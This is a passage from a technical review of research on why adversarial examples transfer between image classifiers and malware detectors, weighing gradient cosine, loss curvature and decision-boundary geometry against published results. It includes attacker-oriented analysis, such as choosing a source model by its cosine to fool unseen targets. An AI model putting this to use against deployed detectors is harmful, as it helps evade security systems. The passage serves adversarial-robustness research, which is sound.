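$$\Delta \ell_t \approx L\,\|g_t\|_2 \cos(g_s, g_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} h L^2$$

Write the length as $L = kr$ and divide by the required rise, $A = r\|g_t\|_2$. This gives

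$$\frac{\Delta \ell_t}{A} \approx k\cos(g_s, g_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} c k^2, \qquad c = \frac{h r}{\|g_t\|_2}$$

With a cosine of 0.02 and $k$ = 19, the first term is 0.38, so the attack fails without curvature. It succeeds if $c$ is about 0.0034. For a perturbation of length $r$, this curvature would add less than 0.2% of the required rise, so it would be hard to notice near the image. Noise with $k$ = 29 and a cosine of zero needs a $c$ of about 0.0024 to cause an error. Similarly mild curvature could therefore explain both the transferred attacks and the errors under noise.

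This only works if the target's loss curves upward along the relevant directions. Two papers provide some evidence that networks have such directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that decision boundaries near natural images are almost flat in most directions and curved in a few, and that one network's curved directions are largely the same from image to image. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) moved images along both curved and flat directions. Along the positively curved ones, moving an image either way raised the score of a given class until it overtook the others. Along the flat ones, even large changes had almost no effect. An effect that is the same whichever way the image moves along a direction doesn't appear in the gradient, so two networks could share it and still have a gradient cosine of zero.

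These studies show that curved directions recur across images, but transfer requires them to recur across networks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* found single perturbations that fool a network on most images, and many of them also fooled other ImageNet networks, which is indirect evidence that curved directions recur across networks too.

More recent measurements fit the curvature explanation less well. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of boundaries near CIFAR-10 test images. At every boundary point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. For ordinary networks the average curvature tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bends away from the image. This would make a random perturbation less effective than it would be with a flat boundary. The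 errors under noise on ImageNet suggest the opposite. The two results may differ because of the datasets, or because Paiton and colleagues measured curvature close to the image, whereas noise of size 36.5 moves an image much further.

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) fitted a regression to the accuracy that remains after a transferred attack. Gradient similarity and curvature were both highly significant predictors, so curvature helps predict transfer beyond what the cosine alone predicts. The lower bound in *TRS* is less informative here because it guarantees almost the same transfer when the similarity $S$ is 0.04 as when the gradients are orthogonal. The bound depends on $S$ through $\sqrt{1 - S}$, which is 0.98 in the first case and 1 in the second.

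The most direct evidence that transfer depends on more than the gradient would be attacks that transfer between networks whose cosine is zero or negative. The small convolutional networks in *FlyHack* had an average cosine of −0.08, yet 29% of attacks transferred when their size was set separately for each source network, and 50% transferred at a fixed size. I wouldn't rely on this result, because there were only 24 outcomes in each case and an average of −0.08 can include pairs with positive cosines.

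I know of no published measurement of $h$ along another network's gradient. Measuring it would take little compute, since it requires only the target's loss at a few points along the source's gradient.

### Boundaries that are close in many directions

We can also compare the networks' decision boundaries, regardless of their gradients at the clean image. Liu and colleagues did this for a photograph of an anemone fish. They took the plane spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction, and outlined the region where each of the five networks gave the correct label. The outlines nearly coincided, but VGG-16's region also had a small hole near the photograph that the others lacked. A small perturbation into the hole would fool only VGG-16, while one that crossed the outer boundary would probably fool all five networks. This matches the difference between small and large perturbations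 in the first table, although it is only one image.

The networks also tended to make the same mistakes. Among images attacked on VGG-16 that two networks both misclassified, the two gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time. Some wrong labels are common, but not common enough to explain this. "Jigsaw puzzle" accounted for 12% of ResNet-50's answers and 15% of VGG-16's, so the two would agree on it by chance about 2% of the time, but they gave the same wrong label 23% of the time. Targeted attacks made on a single network transferred only 0% to 4% of the time. Networks therefore seem to be more alike in where the correct class ends than in how an image must change to reach a particular wrong class.

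The networks' boundaries can coincide at this scale even though their gradients are nearly orthogonal. In the earlier example, two losses had the same slope but unrelated ripples, and the cosine between their gradients was about 0.07. A ripple can change a pixel's contribution to the loss by at most 0.2, however far the pixel moves. The slope's contribution keeps growing with the length of the perturbation, so the effect of a long perturbation depends more on the slope, which the two losses share.

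Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries on handwritten digits. They moved each test image in an adversarial direction, towards the nearest test image of another class, and in a random direction, and recorded how far it went before each model changed its answer. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image. Along a neural network's own adversarial direction, its boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from another network's boundary. The attack's perturbations had a length of 5, long enough to cross both boundaries.

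This result doesn't settle the puzzle for ImageNet, because gradients agree well on digits. The close boundaries there reflect the same agreement as the high cosines. If the loss were linear and the two networks had the same $r$, a gap of 0.32 at a distance of 1.64 would imply a cosine of 1.64 / 1.96 = 0.84. The networks that Demontis and colleagues trained to tell 8s from 9s had cosines of 0.65 to 0.80.

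Tramèr and colleagues also proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with a given gradient. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines of these directions with the gradient sum to at most 1. A perturbation of length $25r$ needs a cosine of only 0.04 to cross a flat boundary, so up to 625 perpendicular directions could all work. The source's gradient only has to be close enough to one of them.

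An attacker still can't choose a direction at random, because 625 dimensions are only 0.4% of the 150,528 in an ImageNet image. On digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 adversarial directions per image for one fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only 2 transferred. A source network can therefore have many adversarial directions of which few transfer.

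Paiton and colleagues looked for close boundaries in up to 50 perpendicular directions around each CIFAR-10 image. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. Flat boundaries could not produce this, because CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes and so at most nine flat boundaries around the correct class. A search that always took the shortest perpendicular perturbation would find no more boundaries after nine directions. An imperfect search and the limits on pixel values would change this count somewhat, but 50 close directions are still strong evidence that the boundary is curved. Paiton and colleagues studied single networks, so their results don't show whether two networks share these directions.

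If the boundaries of different networks do coincide, the likely cause is the training data. To test this, Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s towards the wrong class without using any model. They moved each image a distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from at least 98% to 39% for a linear model, 43% for a fully connected network, 51% for a quadratic model and 76% for a convolutional one. A direction computed from the data alone can therefore cause errors in several kinds of model.

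They also built a case in which attacks don't transfer. On the original 3s and 7s, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then changed two central pixels so that the product of their values revealed the digit. The quadratic model learned to rely on this product, but the linear model couldn't represent it. Both models remained easy to fool, but perturbations made for one didn't fool the other. Accurate models trained on the same images can therefore have quite different boundaries if they learn different features.

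### Do iterative attacks find a better direction?

An iterative attack's final perturbation might align with the target's gradient better than the first gradient does. The perturbation is roughly a sum of many steps, and summing them could cancel variation specific to the source network, much as averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input does.

This can't be the main explanation, because one step along the clean gradient transferred just as well. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, other networks averaged 18% accuracy after the one-step attack and 20% after the iterative attack with large steps. With GoogLeNet as the source, iteration made the attack clearly weaker, and the three ResNets had 34% to 39% accuracy instead of 17% to 25%.

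The gradients along the attack path don't favour the explanation either. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* found that the source and target gradients grow less similar as an attack proceeds. Chen and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.024 between source and held-out models, which is no higher than most of the clean-image values that Liu and colleagues reported. But neither result measures the final perturbation, and a sum of steps can agree with the target better than any single step does.

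The perturbation-decay study also tested whether closer gradient agreement along the attack path would improve transfer. For ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, it replaced parts of the source's gradient computation with the target's values. Using either the target's pattern of active units or its class probabilities greatly improved transfer. The class probabilities mattered more in the early steps and the active units slightly more at the end. Disagreement along the path therefore limits how well iterative attacks transfer, even if iteration is not what makes them transfer.

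Iteration did help when Liu and colleagues attacked several networks at once. They used four of the five networks as sources and tested perturbations of size about 17 on the fifth. A single step along the ensemble's gradient left the fifth network with 19% to 23% accuracy, and the iterative attack left it with 0% to 6%. A perturbation that fools four networks has to cross four boundaries, so it is less likely to depend on a feature that only one network has, such as the hole in VGG-16's region.

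## How well does the gradient cosine predict transfer?

Attacks can transfer between models even when their gradient cosine is 0.02, but a higher cosine might mean more transfer. If so, an attacker could use the cosine to choose a source model or to guess which images an attack will transfer on. Among simple classifiers, the cosine ranks the sources for any one target almost perfectly when perturbations are small. It doesn't rank targets, and it does worse as perturbations grow. Among deep networks, most of the evidence comes from small, confounded comparisons. For individual images, a 2026 test found that the cosine didn't predict transfer when measured at the clean point and predicted it only weakly when measured along the attack path.

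### A hundred pairs of digit classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested how well the cosine predicts transfer across every pairing of ten source and ten target classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. For each pair, they divided the target's test error under the transferred attack by its error under a white-box attack, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 1. This ratio had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the cosine and a Kendall correlation of 0.72. The Kendall value means that, of two randomly chosen source-target pairs, the one with the higher cosine also has the higher ratio about 86% of the time.

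With a limit of 5, the correlation between the finished perturbations computed on the source and the target followed the cosine even more closely, in an almost linear relationship (Pearson 0.99).

The first-order derivation is about the ratio, but an attacker wants a high error. Demontis and colleagues list the error for every pair, so we can repeat the calculation with the error. Their published values have two decimals, which is probably why the first row below is 0.92 instead of 0.91.

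| Quantity compared with the cosine (L2 limit of 1) | Pairs | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of transferred to white-box error | All 100 | 0.92 |
| Transferred error | All 100 | 0.00 |
| Transferred error, one target at a time | Ten sources for each target | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Transferred error, one source at a time | Ten targets for each source | −0.71 (pooled) |

Over all 100 pairs, the cosine is uncorrelated with the error the attack causes. For a fixed target, it ranks the ten sources almost perfectly by the error they cause. For each of the ten sources, however, targets with higher cosines tend to have lower errors.

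The size of the target's gradients explains the difference, as it did for the two linear SVMs attacked from the same source. Dividing by the white-box error removes most of this effect, which is why the ratio correlates so well with the cosine.

The cosine is therefore better suited to choosing a source model than to predicting which of several targets an attack will fool. Over the ten sources, the average cosine with all the targets has a correlation of 0.99 with the average error caused. An attacker can't compute this average without the targets' gradients, but the cosines among the attacker's own models might be an adequate substitute. The attacker could train several candidate models and attack from the one with the highest average cosine with the others.

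Even this ranking weakens with longer perturbations. With a limit of 5, white-box attacks fool every target on essentially every digit, so the ratio equals the error. Its correlation with the cosine falls to 0.41 because many pairs have already reached 100% error. The strongly regularised linear SVM, for example, causes 100% error on every target, although its cosines with them range from 0.26 to 0.88.

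The cosine is also undefined for some targets that are easy to fool. Demontis and colleagues tested two random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful input gradient. Transferred attacks with a limit of 1 caused error rates of 43% to 54% on these forests, higher than on any of the ten differentiable targets. In one tree, a split checked whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

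### Android malware

Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment with detectors of malicious Android apps. They described each app by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, and let the attacker add features to a malicious app but not remove them. With at most five added features, the Pearson correlation between the cosine and the ratio was 0.69. Kendall's was 0.48, which corresponds to the cosine ordering 74% of comparisons correctly.

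The cosine should predict transfer less well on malware, where the attacker can change only a limited number of features, because this is an L1 limit. If the source's gradient is (3, 2, 2, 2) and the target's is (2, 3, 2, 2), the cosine is 0.95. An attacker who may add one feature picks the first, which raises the target's loss by 2. Adding the second would raise it by 3, so the attack achieves 67% of the white-box gain. A measure suited to the L1 limit would compare only the features that each model ranks highest. This mismatch may partly explain the lower correlation on malware, although the two experiments also differ in their data and in how they measure success.

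### How much evidence do the correlations contain?

Demontis and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for these correlations, but 100 pairs built from ten sources and ten targets aren't 100 independent observations. Predicting each digit cosine from only the source's average cosine and the target's average cosine accounts for 89% of the variation in the table. Only 11% is specific to the pairing, so the table holds little more information than its 20 averages. Those averages come from five learning algorithms at two strengths of regularisation. The ordering within each target is still convincing because it holds for all ten targets, but the p-values overstate how confident we can be that it would extend to a sixth algorithm.

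Including pairs that compare a model with itself can inflate the correlation between gradient cosine and transfer. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, one-step attacks fooled the source network on 95% to 99% of images and the other ImageNet networks on 82% on average. If the 20 rates between different networks had a standard deviation of 6 points and no correlation with the cosines, adding the five self-pairs, each with a cosine of 1 and a success rate of about 97%, would raise the Pearson correlation from 0 to about 0.7. The digit experiment avoids this problem because its sources and targets were trained on separate images. Its correlation stays at 0.92 without the ten pairs that share an algorithm and a regularisation strength.

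A correlation can also come almost entirely from a gap between two groups of models. The highest published correlations I know of are in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018). The study placed autoencoders, which reconstruct a signal and may remove adversarial noise from it, at up to three points in LeNet, a small digit classifier. It generated attacks on the version with all three autoencoders and tested them on the six versions with one or two.

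| Where the target has autoencoders | Gradient cosine | One-step attack | Iterative attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 0.19 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| After the second convolution | 0.22 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| After both convolutions | 0.25 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| At the input | 0.65 | 11.7% | 19.3% | 77.5% |
| At the input and after the first convolution | 0.73 | 13.1% | 22.3% | 89.2% |
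| At the input and after the second convolution | 0.77 | 13.3% | 23.1% | 95.9% |

The Pearson correlations between the cosine and the three success rates are 0.990, 0.997 and 0.997. They mostly reflect whether the target has an autoencoder at the input, as the source does. In the lower half of the table, the cosines rank the targets in the same order as all three success rates. In the upper half, the target with the highest cosine has the lowest success rate under the one-step attack. The six networks are arrangements around one classifier rather than independently trained networks, so the result is weak evidence about separate training runs.

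Jiang and Chen's results show how much a single unusual model can affect a correlation. For six ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training, they measured how stable each network's gradient is under slight noise and how much random resizing helps an attack made on that network. The correlation between the two was −0.87, but it weakened to −0.33 (p = 0.59) without the only ordinary network.

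### Two null or unstable results from 2026

*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* found little relation between gradient alignment and transfer among detectors of cyberattacks on a power grid, each taking eight numbers as input. It measured transfer by the fall in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores on the two classes. Across pairs of different models, the Spearman correlation between alignment at unperturbed inputs and this fall was 0.20 (p = 0.70).

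A correlation of 0.20 has that p-value when there are six pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.9, which includes the 0.69 from the malware experiment. The result is therefore too imprecise to be evidence that the cosine predicts transfer poorly.

The damage measure also had problems. The ordinary neural network used as a source labelled 96.6% of records as attacks, when 71% of them were. Adversarial attacks crafted on it lowered the quantum-circuit classifier's macro-F1 by 0.268, but those in the other direction lowered the network's by only 0.058, although the alignments were similar. A network that gives nearly every record the same label has few correct predictions for an adversarial attack to change. After the network was refitted with balanced class weights, the two drops were 0.211 and 0.242. We would expect similar alignments to go with similar drops,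 but the alignments come from the original fit.

Direction also mattered little for some targets. Gradient alignment with the two kernel-based detectors was indistinguishable from random, yet transferred attacks still damaged them. For the classical kernel machine, moving every input by the same random displacement reproduced 83% of the damage. The first-order approximation no longer holds for perturbations of that size, so no measure of gradient direction could have ranked those pairs well.

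*FlyHack*, the 2026 study of fly-vision models, also gives no clear answer. Its fly models had a higher average cosine than its convolutional networks (0.14 against −0.08), but which group had the higher transfer rate depended on whether all attacks were the same size or the size was set separately for each source network. The convolutional networks' two transfer rates, each based on only 24 outcomes, differ by about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of outcomes were independent. Even without noise, we should expect the ranking to change in this way when the two groups' gradients differ in size, because a fixed perturbation is then large for one group and small for the other. I wouldn't count the study as evidence for or against the cosine.

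### Deep networks with different training

How well the cosine ranks sources for a fixed target depends on the sources having similarly smooth losses. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) used six ResNet-18 sources, trained with different methods, to attack the same ordinary VGG-16. The Pearson correlation between cosine and success rate, calculated from that study's data, is 0.88 when each pixel can change by up to 4/255 and 0.68 when the limit is 8/255. The sources also differ in smoothness, which matters more at the larger limit. Six sources and one target are too few to determine either correlation precisely, but the decline fits what happens on digits as perturbations grow.

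Jiang and Chen measured a more extreme case on ImageNet. They generated adversarial examples on six ResNet-50s that differed only in their adversarial training budget, then tested them on two ordinary transformers. The attack used 500 images, ran for ten steps, and changed each pixel by at most 16/255.

| Training budget of the source, per pixel | Success against Swin-B | Success against ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
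| None | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 62.6% |

In the 2023 study, a source's cosine with ordinary targets fell gradually as its training budget grew. If the same holds for these six networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 has the highest cosine with both targets, even though it is the worst source against each. The cosine would still rank the five robust sources correctly, because both it and the success rate would fall as the training budget grew from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

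This inference extrapolates the trend in the cosine from smaller networks and datasets, so a direct measurement on these six would be useful. If the inference holds, an attacker who chose a source by its cosine would lose about half of the available success rate. The prediction must also include the curvature of the source's loss, which agrees with the 2020 regression, where gradient similarity and curvature both predicted transfer.

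### Which images transfer?

A measure that ranks pairs of models perfectly may still not predict which images an attack works on, because the size of the target's gradient and the distance to its decision boundary also vary between images.

Jiang and Chen asked the narrower question of whether changes in alignment identify the images for which random resizing and padding changes an attack's outcome. Many attacks resize and pad the image randomly at each step, which helps when the source is an ordinary network and hurts when the source is adversarially trained. For some images, an attack that transfers without resizing and padding fails with it, or the reverse. Jiang and Chen used 500 ImageNet images, kept those that both networks classified correctly, and repeated the test for eight pairs of source and target.

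| Measured for each image | Pairs with a significant correlation | Median size of the correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign alignment at the clean point | 0 of 8 | 0.02 | not reported |
| Sign alignment averaged over the attack path | 8 of 8 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| Target's loss summed over the path | 7 of 8 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.35 |
| Target's margin summed over the path | 8 of 8 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

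Sign alignment here means the cosine between the signs of the two gradients. For the clean point, the experiment compared how much resizing changed this cosine with whether resizing changed the result of the attack. The zero out of eight therefore doesn't show that the ordinary gradient cosine fails to predict which images transfer. Testing that would require computing the ordinary cosine at each clean image, attacking without resizing, and comparing the cosines of the images that transferred with those of the images that didn't.

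Still, the results are convincing evidence that the change in alignment at the clean point does not predict which attacks resizing will spoil. For one pair, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source and Swin-B as the target, 311 images remained, and resizing spoiled a successful attack on 18.5% of them. The average change in alignment was −0.0001 for the images with spoiled attacks and +0.0001 for those whose outcome stayed the same. When the researchers sorted the images into five groups by change in alignment, resizing spoiled the attack on 17% to 21% of the images in each group.

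Jiang and Chen attribute the null result to a mismatch between their measurement, which concerns the start of the attack, and the outcome, which depends on all ten steps. Noise may also contribute, because they estimated each image's change in alignment from ten random resizings, and any error in that estimate weakens the correlation. Changes as small as 0.0001 would be hard to distinguish from such errors.

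The path averages predict transfer better, but still weakly. Correlations of 0.22 and 0.34 correspond to about 5% and 12% of the variation in outcomes. The strongest separation came from summing the margin, which is how far the target is from changing its answer, over the path. In one pair, resizing spoiled the attack on 4% of the images in the lowest fifth by this sum and 34% of those in the highest fifth. But the margin at the last step determines whether the attack succeeds, so the sum partly contains the outcome it is meant to predict. An attacker couldn't use any of the three path measures in advance, because all of them require access to the target.

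Averaged over images, the clean-point measurement does give some information about transfer. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, resizing raised the sign alignment with all three targets, by 0.0053 on average. Cosines of 0.02 to 0.04, like those of Liu and colleagues, would correspond to a sign alignment of about 0.013 to 0.025, so an increase of 0.0053 would be 20% to 40% of the original value, large enough to matter to an attack.

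With adversarially trained sources, the average change was −0.0004, which would be only 2% to 3% of the same values. But resizing lowered one of these sources' success by about 10 points, and Jiang and Chen reject the change at the clean point as an explanation for a drop this large. Alignment along the path and success changed in the same direction for all eight pairs, but these aren't eight separate confirmations because some pairs share a source or a target.

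### Changing the cosine through training

Every correlation so far compares models that also differ in other ways. Training networks to have a high or low cosine is a stronger test of whether the cosine itself affects transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles* trained eight pairs of LeNets on handwritten digits to have parallel input gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. An iterative attack computed on one network in a pair then had a median success rate on the other of about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

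This is the most direct evidence that the cosine affects transfer, but the size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons:

- The experiment has no ordinary pairs, trained without either goal. Part of the difference of 75 points may come from making the gradients more parallel than they would normally be, so the effect of lowering the cosine from its usual value could be much smaller.
- The attack could change each pixel by up to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit allows any image at all, and only the attack's step size and number of steps restrain it.
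- The rates count what the study calls relevant transfers. Elsewhere in the study, this term covers only cases in which both networks give the same wrong answer. If it has the same meaning here, the perpendicular pairs may be fooled more often than 17% of the time, with different wrong answers.
- Each pair trained together towards a shared goal, so the networks are not independently trained. The result shows what would happen if two networks had perpendicular gradients, but not how often separate training runs produce them.

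Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty is a second intervention, and it made an ensemble of five networks far harder to fool. However, it lowers the cosines between the networks in the target ensemble, while transfer depends on the cosine between the source and the target, which the penalty doesn't control directly.

The penalty can also protect the ensemble by shrinking its gradient. If the five members' gradients have length 1 and a pairwise cosine of $\rho$, their average has length $\sqrt{(1 + 4\rho)/5}$. This is 0.66 for $\rho$ = 0.3, 0.45 for $\rho$ = 0 and 0.2 for $\rho$ = −0.2. Lowering $\rho$ from 0.3 to −0.2 would make the ensemble's gradient 3.3 times shorter, so a small perturbation in any given direction would raise its loss 3.3 times less. The ensemble would also resist small white-box attacks better, so the fall in the success rate can't be attributed to gradient direction alone.

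The perturbation-decay study used a cleaner intervention, substituting the target's values into the source's gradient. This improved transfer without changing the target, so the size of the target's gradients and its decision boundaries stayed the same. The substituted values could still help over many steps in ways that a cosine at one point doesn't measure.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles* shows that gradient length alone can have a large effect on attack success. The study trained LeNets with a penalty that pushed the gradient length towards a chosen value, using eight random seeds for each value. The success rate of an iterative white-box attack rose clearly with the length. It also varied widely between networks with almost the same training settings, which the study attributes to differences in gradient length. A training method that lowers the cosine could easily change the length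 too, so an experiment must measure or match the lengths before attributing the whole fall in transfer to the cosine.
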